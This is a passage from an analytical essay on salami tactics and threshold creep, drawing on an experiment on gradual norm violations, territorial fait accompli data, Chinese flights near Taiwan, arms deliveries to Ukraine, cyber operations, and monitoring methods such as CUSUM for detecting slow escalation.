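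In Yeung's experiment, 70 per cent of respondents kept the governor after the mildest action, but nearly three-quarters of them had voted to remove him by the end. The rising order also left him with no more loyal supporters than the falling order did. It should have left him with more if slow growth had led many people to accept what they would otherwise have rejected. This comparison is the strongest reason in the experiment to doubt that people are blind to gradual change.

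The running total does not explain everything either. The mixed order opened with the third most harmful action, and its total harm stayed above that of the rising order until the last action. Voters who added up the harm should have removed the governor noticeably sooner in the mixed order than in the rising one. Yeung suggests another possibility, that people give too much weight to the first thing they learn. An attempt to take over the election commission may alarm people more as a governor's first action than it would a year later. The experiment cannot separate the effect of coming first from the effect of the action itself, because the attempt to take over the election commission always came first in the falling order and never came first in the others.

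The results also count against one use of Grillo and Prato's theory, in which a leader opens with a serious threat, partly backs down, and gains from the relief. About half the respondents in the falling order had voted to remove the governor before he did anything milder. But he never backed down after a violation; he followed it with another, and a third of those who had forgiven the first voted against him after the second. Yeung did not design the experiment to test any particular model, and it doesn't show whether a real retreat would have won people back.

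Some features of the design probably made respondents stricter than they would be in real life. The governor was imaginary, so nobody had years of attachment to him, and he offered no excuses. There were no quiet months in which people could forget about him, and no opponent they might like even less. Respondents were asked six times whether to remove him, which may have encouraged them to change their answer eventually. Sixty per cent voted at some point to remove even the governor who had broken no democratic principle. Because these features were the same for every order of violations, they cast more doubt on the overall level of resistance than on the difference between the orders.

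The experiment's short duration is a more serious limitation for studying baselines. The story covered 15 months, but Yeung's respondents read it in one sitting, with the first action still fresh in their minds when they reached the sixth. The moving baseline that Moore and colleagues found in posts about the weather depended on conditions two to eight years earlier. The experiment is therefore evidence against numbness that sets in from one step to the next, but it cannot rule out a slower loss of the old baseline through forgetting or generational replacement.

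The respondents also lost nothing by objecting, and most objected even when the governor had begun with the mildest violation. This is consistent with their having kept track of what he had done. A government deciding whether to seize a patrol boat has more to lose, and like the defender in Fearon's model, it may notice every step and still not resist any of them.

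## What the record of disputes between states shows

Altman has compiled the fullest list of cases in which one state took part of another's territory. From 1918 to 2016, states seized land by fait accompli 112 times and won cessions through public threats only 13 times. Maass's nine-to-one ratio comes from these figures. But *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (The National Interest, 2018) points out that in 28 of the 112 cases, the victim was trying to immediately retake its land, which Altman counts as a separate grab. Without those 28, the ratio is between six and seven to one. The gap is much wider after 1945, with 82 grabs and two cessions.

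The ratio compares numbers of successes, so it doesn't show that a grab is more likely to work than a threat. Governments may have made few threats. The 13 cessions also include only those that followed publicly declared threats, which leaves out any state that gave up territory after a private warning.

By Altman's count, about two-thirds of the land grabs were aimed at ambiguous borders or awkwardly placed islands. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Altman (2020) later found that challengers increasingly chose places with few inhabitants and no garrison. Seizures of that kind have not declined. Outside small islands and unpopulated areas, however, violent bids for territory have fallen from about one a year to almost none, according to The Economist.

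Altman's book *Taking Territory* (2026) extends the record to 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024. This total includes failures, so it isn't an update of the 112. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), one of the book's findings is that miscalculated faits accomplis sparked many of the wars since 1945. In the older data, a third of the original grabs (28 of 84) met an immediate attempt to retake the land. Islands were much safer to seize. Altman counted 36 island grabs from 1918 to 2018, 28 of them unique, and only the one in the Falklands led to war. If faits accomplis did start many wars, most of those wars must have begun on the mainland.

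### Seizures and slices

These figures don't measure how often small gains add up. A state that takes one hill with no prospect of taking another hasn't used salami tactics. Altman's way of counting could even suggest a series of gains where there was none. If one army takes a hill and the other takes it back, he counts two grabs, though neither army has advanced.

The motives for these land grabs also suggest that many were isolated events. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the value of the land usually cannot explain why states seize such small areas. They trace many of the attempts to the career incentives of military officers, who gain from being seen to take territory and may need only one small seizure to win a promotion.

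A list of seizures could still help to test the idea. Researchers could check whether the challenger in each pair of rivals later seized more, and whether this happened more often when the first seizure had gone unanswered. However, defenders don't choose at random which seizures to answer, so even a clear difference would need careful interpretation.

### Chinese flights near Taiwan

Altman's list does not include campaigns that never take land. The best-documented one is in the air around Taiwan. Both sides long observed a *median line* down the strait, which an American general had drawn in the 1950s, and Chinese military aircraft rarely crossed it. After two Chinese fighters did so in March 2019, President Tsai Ing-wen ordered Taiwan's air force to forcefully expel any aircraft that crossed again. In September 2020, during a series of crossings, China's foreign ministry said the line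 did not exist.

Taiwan's territorial airspace extends 12 nautical miles from its coast. Its air defence identification zone, in which it expects aircraft to identify themselves, is much larger, and most of it is international airspace.

In 2020, when the defence ministry began to publish regular figures, it counted about 380 Chinese military flights into the zone. The Jamestown Foundation's *Military Implications of PLA Aircraft Incursions in Taiwan’s Airspace 2024* and Janes, a defence publisher, both compiled later totals from the ministry's data (the PLA is the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces). They don't quite agree:

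| Year | Jamestown Foundation | Janes |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 953 | 972 |
| 2022 | 1,732 | 1,597 |
| 2023 | 1,703 | 1,669 |
| 2024 | 3,070 | 3,615 |

The Jamestown Foundation describes its figures as crossings of the Taiwan Strait median line, while Janes counts flights into Taiwan's air defense identification zone. *Enemy Threats and R.O.C. Armed Forces Preparedness* (2025), from Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense, combines crossings with flights into Taiwan's southwestern and eastern airspace in one category. Before August 2022 most flights went to the southwest and few crossed the line, so the totals for the early years are a poor measure of how often aircraft crossed it.

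Chinese military flights around Taiwan reached a new high in 2025. Ghana News Agency's *Number of Chinese military aircraft around Taiwan reaches record high* (2025) reported that 3,570 aircraft had entered the area around Taiwan by 15 December. ANI, an Indian news agency, puts the full year at 3,867 on the narrower count and 5,317 for all flights around the island, or about 15 a day. Flights fell in 2026. The monthly figures in Connell's *Surge Before the Summit* (2026) total 2,032 flights of all kinds from January to September, or between seven and eight a day.

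On the Jamestown figures, the total number of flights rose by about 80 per cent in 2022, hardly changed in 2023, and rose by another 80 per cent in 2024, whereas a challenger following the rule for the radar post would have added a few flights every week. The 2022 jump came with China's large exercises after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei in August. Crossings of the median line then became routine. Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing calls a separatist, became president in May 2024, and TaiwanPlus' *Why Does China Intrude Into Taiwan's Air Defense Identification Zone?* reports an average of more than 300 crossings a month since then. It also quotes an analyst, Tristan Tang, who thinks the record activity of 2025 came mainly from the Chinese military's need for training. Until 2026, flights stayed near each new level after the crisis passed, but that could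 happen without a plan to advance in small steps.

Taiwan's response changed. In October 2020 its defence minister told parliament that the air force had scrambled almost 3,000 times that year, at a cost of nearly $900 million. The following March a deputy minister said that it no longer sent fighters up every time and often tracked the intruders with ground-based missiles instead. A typical daily report from December 2025, the Ministry of National Defense's *PLA Activities* (2025), lists 29 aircraft, 19 of which had crossed the median line, and says that Taiwan monitored them and used patrol aircraft, ships and coastal missile systems. This is threshold creep in the strict sense, because Tsai had promised to expel aircraft that crossed. Unlike many claims of threshold creep, this one rests on a stated limit and an earlier practice.

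Closer to the island, Taiwan made its limit stricter. In October 2022 the defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said that Taiwan would treat a Chinese aircraft's entry into its territorial airspace as a first strike. It had previously used that term only for an attack with shells or missiles. Taiwan still made exceptions in early 2024, when Chinese balloons drifted over the island and the defence ministry judged most of them to be weather balloons and let them pass.

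Officials attributed the 2021 change to the cost of fuel, maintenance and flying hours, which fits a defender that finds responding too expensive. The ministry still seems to regard the flights as dangerous. It warns that they shorten the time Taiwan would have to react to an attack and make it easier for an exercise to turn into one. If the ministry is right, each advance makes later ones harder to stop, as in Fearon's model when a challenger's gains add to its strength.

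News reports give better evidence of a moving baseline. In April 2021, 25 aircraft in a day made the headline of Focus Taiwan's *25 PLA planes fly through Taiwan's ADIZ on Monday, most this year* (2021). In September 2025, the Ministry of National Defense's *Defense News* (2025) also reported 25, though only 14 of them crossed the median line, and described them as part of a "joint combat readiness patrol", which China was by then running three or four times a month. The headline figure in Focus Taiwan's *90 PLA warplanes cross Taiwan Strait median line as China stages drills* (2025) was more than three times as high. Whether Connell's count for September 2026 looks high or low depends just as much on the period it is compared with. The 255 flights were 47 per cent more than in August and 43 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Of these, 181 entered the identification zone, still more than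 twice the monthly average for 2021.

The United States never announced a limit on the flights, so we can't show that its threshold crept. It protested, sold Taiwan weapons and sent warships through the strait. President Biden said four times in 2021 and 2022 that American forces would defend the island, and each time officials added that policy had not changed. These responses tracked political crises more closely than the monthly number of flights. During the exercises of December 2025, President Trump told reporters that he wasn't worried, because China had been holding naval exercises in the area for 20 years. Exercises that large and that close to Taiwan had begun much more recently.

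If China abruptly returned to 15 flights a day, the drop in flights in 2026 would serve as the interruption test described earlier. A stronger reaction than in 2025 would suggest that the baseline had shifted.

### Weapons for Ukraine

In Ukraine, the side resisting the invasion took the small steps. Russia tried to limit the weapons that Western governments could supply, and those governments exceeded the limit one type of weapon at a time. Russia was defending that limit, even though it had started the war.

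In March 2022, two weeks into Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the Pentagon rejected a Polish plan to transfer MiG-29 fighters through an American base, partly because Moscow might mistake it for an escalation. The United States sent howitzers in April and, in June, HIMARS rocket launchers with a range of about 80 kilometres, after Ukraine promised not to fire them into Russia. The Russian foreign ministry warned in September that supplying longer-range missiles would cross a red line and make the United States a party to the war. Germany and the United States agreed to provide modern tanks in January 2023, and that spring Poland and Slovakia delivered MiG-29s. British Storm Shadow cruise missiles arrived in May, American ATACMS ballistic missiles in October, and F-16 fighters in the summer of 2024. In November 2024 Biden allowed Ukraine to fire ATACMS into Russia.

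Russia did not openly attack a NATO country over any of these deliveries. By June 2022 Colas had told the US Army War College that the West had crossed many of Russia's red lines without a response, and that this showed Russia lacked either the means or the will to respond. That claim was too strong for the whole war, because in November 2024 Russia loosened its doctrine's conditions for using nuclear weapons and fired a new intermediate-range missile at Dnipro. Some of the sabotage in Europe that Diaz describes may also have been a response to the deliveries.

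The political scientist Austin Carson defended gradual increases in military aid in *The Missing Escalation in Ukraine* (2023), arguing that they gave Moscow no single shock to react to. Altman had argued in *The West Worries Too Much About Escalation in Ukraine* (2022) that NATO could do much more without provoking an attack. He thought the important line was between arming Ukraine and fighting Russia directly. If he is right, the suppliers could have made the same increases all at once.

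Critics of the slow approach say that it gave Russia time to adapt. HIMARS rockets destroyed many ammunition depots in the summer of 2022, after which Russia moved its supplies further back and learned to jam the rockets' satellite guidance. While Western governments debated tanks that winter, Russian engineers built the fortifications that stopped Ukraine's offensive in 2023. In September 2024 the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, argued against strikes inside Russia because the aircraft dropping glide bombs had already moved out of ATACMS range, which the critics saw as a result of the delay. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, replied that more than 200 other military sites were still within range.

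Some of this adaptation would have happened anyway. Russia would have learned to jam the rockets whenever they arrived, and crews needed months of training before they could use the tanks. But gradual delivery removed surprise and the chance to use several new weapons together before Russia could counter any of them.

It is harder to say what gradualness prevented. Bob Woodward reports in *War* (2024) that in the autumn of 2022 American intelligence put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50 per cent if Russia's forces around Kherson were surrounded. A large early delivery of weapons might have made such a sudden defeat more likely. In August 2024, however, Ukraine sent its army into Russia's Kursk region without escalating gradually, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. President Zelensky said that the idea of Russian red lines had collapsed. But Kursk was Ukraine's own operation, carried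 out two years later, when Russia was in less danger of losing. The evidence that the slow approach had a drawback is better than the evidence that it was necessary, because the adaptation left visible traces, such as relocated depots, while any escalation that gradualness may have prevented left none. A small reduction in the risk of nuclear war could still have outweighed that drawback.

### Do cyber operations add up?

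Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett make the strongest claim for accumulation in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022). They argue that computer networks keep rival states in constant contact and always develop new weaknesses. A state can therefore exploit one weakness after another without threatening anyone, keep each operation well below an armed attack, and gain strategically from the total. Fischerkeller calls the individual gains cyber faits accomplis. Unlike a land grab, such a gain may last simply because the victim hasn't noticed it.

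Theft provides the best evidence that small cyber operations can add up to a large gain. A United Nations panel investigated suspected North Korean cyberattacks between 2017 and 2023 that had brought in about $3 billion, and the FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of another $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. A government under sanctions can spend that money on missiles, and no single theft has led to a war. Stolen information can also help with later operations. The intruders who took the records of about 21.5 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, in a breach disclosed in 2015, could use them to identify officials to target.

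Lennart Maschmeyer doubts that disruptive operations achieve much. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) he argues that an attacker who gains speed, intensity or control usually loses some of the other two. An intruder who wants a large effect needs time to learn the system, and if he hurries he is more likely to be discovered or to lose control. Maschmeyer examined five major Russian operations against Ukraine and concluded that this trade-off had limited the strategic value of all five. In December 2015, after months of preparation, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers, but engineers restored it within six hours. The NotPetya malware of June 2017 did far more damage and spread well beyond Ukraine, even reaching the Russian oil company Rosneft.

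In *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared the timing of cyberattacks and fighting in eastern Ukraine, and found that the cyberattacks had no visible effect on the fighting. That doesn't rule out a slower effect on Ukraine's politics or economy. But after eight years of hacking, propaganda and limited war, Russia still did not have the Ukrainian government it wanted, and it invaded in 2022.

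Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different operations. Stolen money and designs stay with the thief, so a series of thefts can add up even if each is small. A power cut ends when engineers restore the supply, and the victim may improve its defences afterwards, so ten blackouts need not leave the attacker any better placed than one. Fischerkeller and his co-authors have their strongest case where the gains last, but even there nobody has measured how much those gains have changed the balance of power between states. North Korea, for example, might have built the same missiles without stolen money by cutting other spending.

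### The Falklands and Kargil

In 1976 Argentina quietly set up a base on Southern Thule, an uninhabited British island in the far South Atlantic. Britain found out, protested, and left the Argentines there. On 2 April 1982 Argentina landed troops on the Falkland Islands, which had about 1,800 residents and a small garrison of Royal Marines. The troops had orders to avoid killing any of the marines. Argentina's military rulers hoped that Britain would negotiate, but within three days the first ships of a British task force had sailed. Argentina surrendered that June, after about 900 people had died in the war.

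General Leopoldo Galtieri, who led Argentina's junta, told the journalist Oriana Fallaci during the Falklands War that he had thought a British military response very unlikely. He had some grounds for this. Britain had announced that it would withdraw HMS Endurance, its only naval ship regularly in the area, and a new nationality law denied many islanders full British citizenship. The junta also hoped that the United States would stay neutral, because Argentina had been helping it in Central America.

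Southern Thule is a useful comparison because it involved the same two governments and an island in the same ocean. Britain had tolerated a base on an empty island for more than five years, but the junta could infer little from that about whether Britain would tolerate the occupation of a town whose residents wanted to remain British. In Maass's terms, the junta misjudged what Britain thought it had lost. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher's government had failed to prevent the landing, and it would also have struggled to survive if it had done nothing.

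In the winter of 1998–99, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between India and Pakistan, and occupied mountain posts near Kargil that Indian troops left each winter. India discovered the soldiers in May. The planners, a small group of generals around Pervez Musharraf, expected India to find the heights too difficult to retake. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the generals thought other governments would press for a ceasefire before India could do much.

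Pakistan's planners correctly expected the heights to be hard to retake, but they underestimated the losses India would accept to do it. More than 500 Indian soldiers died. The posts overlooked the road that supplied Indian forces further north, so India had reason to fear what would follow if it let Pakistan stay. India used artillery and aircraft but kept its forces on its own side of the Line of Control, which made Pakistan look like the only country breaking the rules. Pakistan had also claimed that the men on the peaks were independent Kashmiri fighters, so it couldn't openly reinforce them or argue for their right to be there. In July, after meeting President Bill Clinton in Washington, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif agreed to a withdrawal.

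Colas says that Altman's research shows a vigorous military response is often enough to make a fait accompli fail, and Kargil is a good example. Unlike the defender in Fearon's model, India had choices other than acceptance or a general war. But by Altman's count, Kargil is also one of only two times that nuclear powers have fought each other. The other was the 1969 clash between China and the Soviet Union over Zhenbao Island.

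### Which steps get noticed

If Argentina had stopped at Southern Thule, very few people would have heard of its base there. The base came to be seen as a warning Britain had missed only because Argentina invaded the Falklands in 1982. In November 1971, by contrast, Iran took over three small islands in the Persian Gulf, Abu Musa and the two Tunbs, just as British protection of the neighbouring emirates was ending. Nobody drove it out. Iran later tightened its control of Abu Musa but took no other islands from the United Arab Emirates, and writers on salami tactics seldom mention the case.

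This kind of selection can badly distort the record. Suppose defenders leave 100 small steps unanswered, and the challenger goes further after 20 of them. Historians write about all 20, but about only ten of the other 80. A reader who relies on the histories will find that 20 of 30 unanswered steps were followed by another, and will estimate the risk of a further step at two in three instead of one in five.

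The data on flights near Taiwan have a similar problem. The ministry began publishing regular figures only after the flights had become a worry, so there is no equally detailed record of the quieter years for comparison. News reports also favour months that set a new high, and a month with half as many aircraft may get no headline.

Selection can also hide successful slices, because lists of cases omit advances that the victim never detected, a particular problem with cyber operations. They also omit steps that a challenger considered but gave up because it expected a response. A fairer sample would begin with small intrusions from old coast guard logs or border reports, chosen before anyone looked up what happened next.

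## How defenders can keep a limit from moving

Some defenders lose a limit because they stop noticing how far it has moved. Better records would help them, but not a defender like Fearon's, which knowingly gives way. That defender needs a response that is faster or less damaging to itself, or an arrangement that forces the challenger to strike first.

### A fixed date

The simplest fix at the radar post is to stop updating the baseline. The ministry can order the staff to compare each week's flights with the baseline of ten from the year the post opened, which keeps the limit at 13. New officers don't need to know what the early years were like, because the number is in their orders.

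Somebody has to choose the date, though, and the choice can decide the dispute. Colas told the US Army War College that governments make long historical claims to show how much a territory matters to them. In his account, China's claim to the South China Sea goes back to a questionable 1947 map. In 2016 the Chinese side said a 500-year-old book proved the claim, but when the BBC tried to interview the book's finder, the book was lost. A neighbour that once patrolled the strait every day will propose a date from those years. A fixed date is therefore most useful if the defender and its allies agreed on it before the dispute began.

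A fixed baseline also allows permanent use of the margin. The neighbour can fly 13 patrols every week, three more than normal, without ever breaking the rule.

### Adding up small excesses

Factories have a similar problem when a machine drifts slightly out of adjustment and no single part looks wrong. One solution is the *CUSUM* rule, short for cumulative sum, which NIST's *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a handbook from the US standards institute, sets out. For increases, the inspector keeps a running total

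*S*(*t*) = the larger of 0 and *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *m* − *k*

where *x*(*t*) is the latest measurement, *m* the normal level and *k* a small allowance. He raises the alarm when *S* passes a limit *h*. The allowance stops ordinary variation from building up, and the total never falls below zero, so a long quiet spell earns no credit against later excesses. A common rule of thumb sets *k* at half the shift that the inspector wants to catch, and *h* at four or five standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely the readings normally scatter).

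Suppose the weekly count of flights has a standard deviation of 3. To catch a lasting rise of 3 flights a week, the staff set *m* to 10, *k* to 1.5 and *h* to 15. Thirteen flights a week then add 1.5 to the total each week, and the alarm sounds in the eleventh week. If the neighbour instead starts at 13 and adds 0.6 every week, as it did when the staff used a running average, the alarm sounds in the sixth week, at 16 flights. With the running average, the neighbour could reach 43 flights a week within a year.

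The usual alternative is a Shewhart chart, on which the inspector reacts only when a single reading lies more than three standard deviations from normal. After a lasting shift of one standard deviation, the limit is still two standard deviations from the new average. Each reading has a probability of about 0.023 of passing it, so the average wait is 1/0.023, or about 44 readings. For CUSUM, NIST gives an average of 10.4 readings if *h* is five standard deviations and 8.4 if it is four. With weekly counts, a Shewhart chart would take about ten months on average to detect the shift, and CUSUM with the higher *h* would take about ten weeks.

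CUSUM, the faster rule, need not produce more false alarms than Shewhart. For charts that watch for both rises and falls, JMP, a maker of statistical software, gives an average of 465 readings between false alarms with CUSUM and 370 with Shewhart. The radar post watches only for rises, so at the same setting CUSUM would average about 930 weeks, or nearly 18 years, between false alarms. But a ministry that tracked 50 such series would get almost three a year. These averages also assume that each reading is independent of the last, whereas flights come in clusters because of exercises and good weather.

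CUSUM is slower to detect a large jump. For a shift of four standard deviations, it takes two readings on average, compared with 1.2 for the Shewhart chart. In the handbook's example, 12 readings lie close to the target of 325 and the 13th jumps to 328.3. The CUSUM total passes its limit at the 14th reading, but a three-standard-deviation rule would have caught the jump at the 13th. A defender can run both, using the three-standard-deviation rule to catch an invasion and CUSUM to catch a slow build-up.

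Counting cumulatively doesn't help much if the baseline is still moving. Suppose the staff add up excesses over their running average instead of over a fixed baseline of ten. A neighbour that adds 0.3 flights a week never gets more than 1.5 ahead of that average. The allowance cancels the excess every week, so the total stays at zero even though the neighbour is flying 26 patrols after 50 weeks.

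The running average is useful if the staff monitor the average itself. NIST describes a chart that compares a weighted average of recent readings with a fixed target. At the radar post, the staff calculate the average as before, but now they compare it with a fixed target of ten. With the post's numbers, the alarm limit for the average is 13, and the neighbour's climb of 0.6 a week pushes the average past that limit in the sixth week.

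### Making slow change visible

A logged alarm has no effect unless someone with authority believes it. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), a study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, suggests that the way officials display a slow change affects how seriously people take it.

Participants saw records from a town with a warming climate. Some saw its temperatures, and others saw only whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers matched the two records so that their trends were equally strong. People who saw the yes-or-no lake record thought climate change had affected the town more. Across experiments with 799 participants, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.26 to 0.54. A randomly chosen person who saw the lake record would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who saw the temperatures about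 61% of the time.

The researchers traced the effect to an illusion of sudden change. People tended to attribute the slow rise in the temperature record to ordinary variation. In the lake record, they tended to see a point when the winters changed, even though the shift was gradual. The result held in a further experiment with real lake and temperature data.

The radar staff could do the same by recording, for each week since the post opened, whether flights exceeded 13. A lasting change from "no" to "yes" would be hard for a minister to overlook, but the record would not distinguish 14 flights from 43. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, an account by the study's authors, reports that people who saw the lake record also judged that the temperature had changed more. A display that corrects for numbness can therefore make people overestimate the change, and a ministry that wanted a confrontation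 could use it for that purpose. The experiments did not measure whether people would pay to stop the change.

### Small responses, agreed in advance

A defender that sees the change clearly may still expect to lose too much from any response. In Maass's model, the defender accepts any loss smaller than *r*/*v* − *x*, where *r* is what it would lose by retaliating, *v* is the chance that retaliation works, and *x* is its fear of later losses. The first recommendation in *Salami Tactics* is to lower *r* by preparing a wider range of responses, including non-military ones.

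For the island's navy, with a cost of 3.5 and a 50 per cent chance of success, that ceiling was 5. Suppose the government trains a salvage crew that could remove a platform under police escort, with a cost of 1.5 and a 40 per cent chance of success. The ceiling falls to 1.5/0.4 − 2, or 1.75. A letter of protest has an even lower cost, but it has almost no chance of removing a platform and leaves the ceiling where it was. In the model, the ceiling depends on the cost of a response divided by its chance of success.

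If the cabinet agrees on a response beforehand, it doesn't have to decide each time whether half a mile of water is worth a crisis. This matters even more to an alliance, where one reluctant member can hold up the rest. The drawback is that the challenger learns what response to expect. If the island always answers a crossing with a fine, a rich neighbour can pay it and keep crossing.

Repeated small responses also wear down the defender, which is why Taiwan stopped scrambling fighters against every Chinese flight. A challenger that can provoke a response with little effort controls how often the defender has to respond. A promise to answer every breach is therefore safe only if the defender could keep doing so for years.

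A defender also risks escalation over trifles, especially if it retaliates somewhere else. Maass suggests that the defender might carry out its own fait accompli against an unrelated interest. Colas, who calls this kind of move "broadening the quarrel", speculated that the United States could cut Chinese student visas in response to expansion in the South China Sea. But Maass also warns that retaliation elsewhere can widen a conflict without offering any clear way to recover what the defender lost. Altman finds that resistance often makes a land grab fail, but this only partly supports small responses because the finding concerns vigorous military ones.

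### Undoing a step before it hardens

Responding quickly keeps *v*, the navy's chance of removing the platform, from falling. On the Saturday of the holiday weekend, the neighbour's platform is a few loose beams and a barge. A month later it is a steel structure with a crew and a gun. If the navy's chance of removing it has dropped from one-half to one-tenth and the operation still costs 3.5, the most valuable reef that the island would give up without a fight rises from 5 to 33.

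Maass therefore advises defenders to watch likely targets closely, fortify the important ones, and lengthen the time a challenger needs to secure control. The rebels at Baton Rouge in 1810 and the unmarked soldiers in Crimea in 2014 caught the local authorities unprepared. Some seizures are small enough to miss. After the 2008 war, Russian forces in Georgia periodically moved border fences forward at night.

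A government that moves quickly has less time to find out what happened. If the navy arrives on Saturday and the barge turns out to belong to a shipwrecked survey crew, the island has started a fight over an accident. The island must also pay to keep ships ready to sail every weekend, including holidays, even though a platform may never appear.

Cumulative counting also makes it harder to respond quickly. The CUSUM rule needs several readings, and a structure on a reef would be finished by then. The rule suits patrols and flights, which the challenger has to repeat to keep up the pressure. These leave almost nothing to reverse, since an aircraft that crosses a line has usually left before anyone can object.

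### Leaving the dangerous move to the challenger

After a fait accompli, the defender has to start any fight. It can avoid this by putting something in the way beforehand, so that the challenger cannot advance without using force.

During the Cold War, the United States, Britain and France kept about 12,000 troops in West Berlin, far too few to hold the city against the Soviet army. Schelling thought they were valuable because they could die. A Soviet advance would have killed soldiers from all three countries, whose governments could not then have treated it as a minor incident. The West only had to stay where it was, which left Moscow to decide whether to start a war. The garrison protected West Berlin from invasion, but it did not prevent the blockade of 1948 or the Wall, because neither required an attack on the troops.

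Maass supports forward deployments such as the battalions that NATO decided in 2016 to send to Poland and the Baltic states. But he prefers troops who can slow an attacker to tripwire forces, whose loss would only guarantee outrage. He thinks Spanish Florida is a better comparison than Berlin for today's disputes on Russia's western borders and in China's nearby seas. Berlin mattered enough to make a threat of war believable. Where the interest is smaller, a government might lose its tripwire force and still decide not to fight, so the troops themselves need to be able to hinder an attack.

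Colas points out that most land grabs since 1990 have been in ungarrisoned places. Troops may have kept challengers away from the other places. But governments tend to garrison valuable land, which challengers may avoid because its owner would fight for it even without a garrison. In the Falklands, a small garrison did not keep Argentina from landing.

Garrisons and patrol bases are expensive, and salami tactics usually target places the defender cares little about. Maass concedes that a government may reasonably decide such places are not worth the investment. It should then avoid announcing a limit there, because losing the land after announcing one would also damage its reputation.

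### NATO and Russian incursions, 2025–2026

On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones flew into Poland, and Polish forces shot some of them down. The following week, Russian fighters spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace, according to Naharnet's *Russian forays into NATO airspace reach unprecedented scale*. Poland and Estonia both called for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty. Members had used Article 4 only seven times before 2025, according to The Baltic Times' *Russia has occasionally strayed into airspace of NATO allies for decades* (2025).

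The political response was quick, but new defences took longer. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, complained that the planned European "drone wall" was coming much too slowly, since the means to intercept drones already existed and governments needed only to buy and deploy them. The analyst Kamen Kirov argues in Gândul's *„Zidul de drone”, Europa cu două viteze și strategia lui Putin* that existing practical arrangements did more, such as the air patrols over the Baltic states and the French aircraft stationed in Romania. In September 2026, Italian jets on the Baltic patrol shot down a drone over Lithuania (ABC News, *NATO jets down drone in Lithuanian airspace*, 2026).

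Two months later, on 20 November, three Russian Kh-101 cruise missiles came down in south-eastern Poland while British and French troops were exercising in the country. UA.News' *An “Air Shield” for Warsaw* (2026) reports that NATO shot down none of them. Ambassadors held an emergency meeting in Brussels, and the alliance promised Poland a surveillance aircraft. Four days after the missiles, a Russian reconnaissance drone spent a few minutes over eastern Poland. Ion's *O nouă incursiune rusească în spațiul aerian al NATO* (2026) reports that the Polish military had permission to destroy the drone but held fire as it turned back, citing the risk to civilians.

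None of this brought the number of incursions down. Frédéric Lemieux, a researcher at Georgetown University, counts violations of NATO airspace from news reports, which he checks against alliance statements and other assessments. He includes drones that were probably but not certainly Russian. Fortune (2026) carried his first results, and Vesti.bg's *Руски дронове над НАТО* (2026) gives his later total alongside figures from Romania's defence ministry:

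| | 2022–24 | 2025 | 2026 (part of year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of NATO airspace (Lemieux) | 15 | 18 | 25 |
| Drone entries into Romania (ministry) | 19 | 9 | 39 |
| Attacks on Ukraine near the Romanian border (ministry) | not given | 28 | 123 |

The ministry's 39 entries into Romania in 2026 exceed Lemieux's 25 violations for the whole alliance, so the two figures cannot measure the same thing. Johnson (2026), in *Russian Drones Have Violated NATO Airspace 144 Times*, cites a third count, by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, of 144 drone incursions in 13 European countries over 15 months. A defender that switched between these definitions could report almost any trend, so it has to keep the same definition as well as the same starting date.

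Drone entries into Romania probably rose in 2026 because Russia attacked targets near the border more than four times as often as in 2025. Many of those targets were presumably Ukrainian ports on the Danube. In both years about one drone entered Romania for every three attacks. That ratio should have fallen if NATO's responses had made Russia more careful, and risen if Russia had grown bolder towards Romania. With only nine entries in 2025, the comparison could miss a moderate change in either direction. It also can't show whether Russia would have attacked so close to the border if it had expected a stronger reaction.

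In September 2025, NATO had difficulty agreeing on a response, and better detection of slow change would not have helped much. Lemieux's annual count had risen from four to six and then tripled in a year, and 20 drones in one night were obvious without a cumulative total. Jenny Mathers, a Russia specialist at Aberystwyth University, said in the Kyiv Independent's *Testing NATO, Russia's 'salami slicing tactics' now threaten Poland, Baltic states* that members had no strong consensus on how to answer ambiguous low-level acts and feared that retaliation would end in war.

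One proposal is to shoot down every Russian drone or missile that enters allied airspace. An Atlantic Council article, relayed in Інше ТВ's *Кремль має намір ескалювати ситуацію проти Європи, щоб позбавити Київ підтримки* (2026), suggests that NATO could extend this over the border regions of western Ukraine without sharply increasing the risk of war. After the November missiles, Poland announced plans for a no-fly zone along its border with Ukraine. A standing order of this kind combines several remedies: the response is small, because the drones and missiles carry no crew, and Russia would know the consequence before it launched.

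Shooting down an attack drone also penalises Russia little, because the drone is built to destroy itself. Shooting down a reconnaissance drone, which is meant to return, inflicts a more useful loss. Shooting down drones works better as protection than as punishment, and it also risks harm on the ground, as the Polish military recognised when it held fire.

The risk of mistakes is a more serious objection to automatic responses. In November 2022 an explosion killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, and investigators concluded that Ukraine's air defences had caused it while fighting off a Russian attack. An alliance committed to striking back at Russia within the hour would have punished the wrong country. Ukrainian drones also stray into the Baltic states, and Kyiv blames Russian jamming. An order to shoot down intruders can still work despite such errors, because an unidentified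 drone over a town is dangerous whoever launched it. Retaliating against Russia, however, requires proof of who was responsible, which takes time to find.

### Changes that a limit should allow

Some movement away from the old position is legitimate, but every remedy so far treats it as a loss. The neighbour may fly more patrols because pirates have appeared in the strait, or because the island's own government asked it to search for a missing ferry. A ministry that still uses ten flights a week as its limit will raise the alarm every week, and its staff will learn to ignore the alarm. A fixed baseline also favours whoever was ahead on the chosen date, which is unfair if that side got ahead by force.

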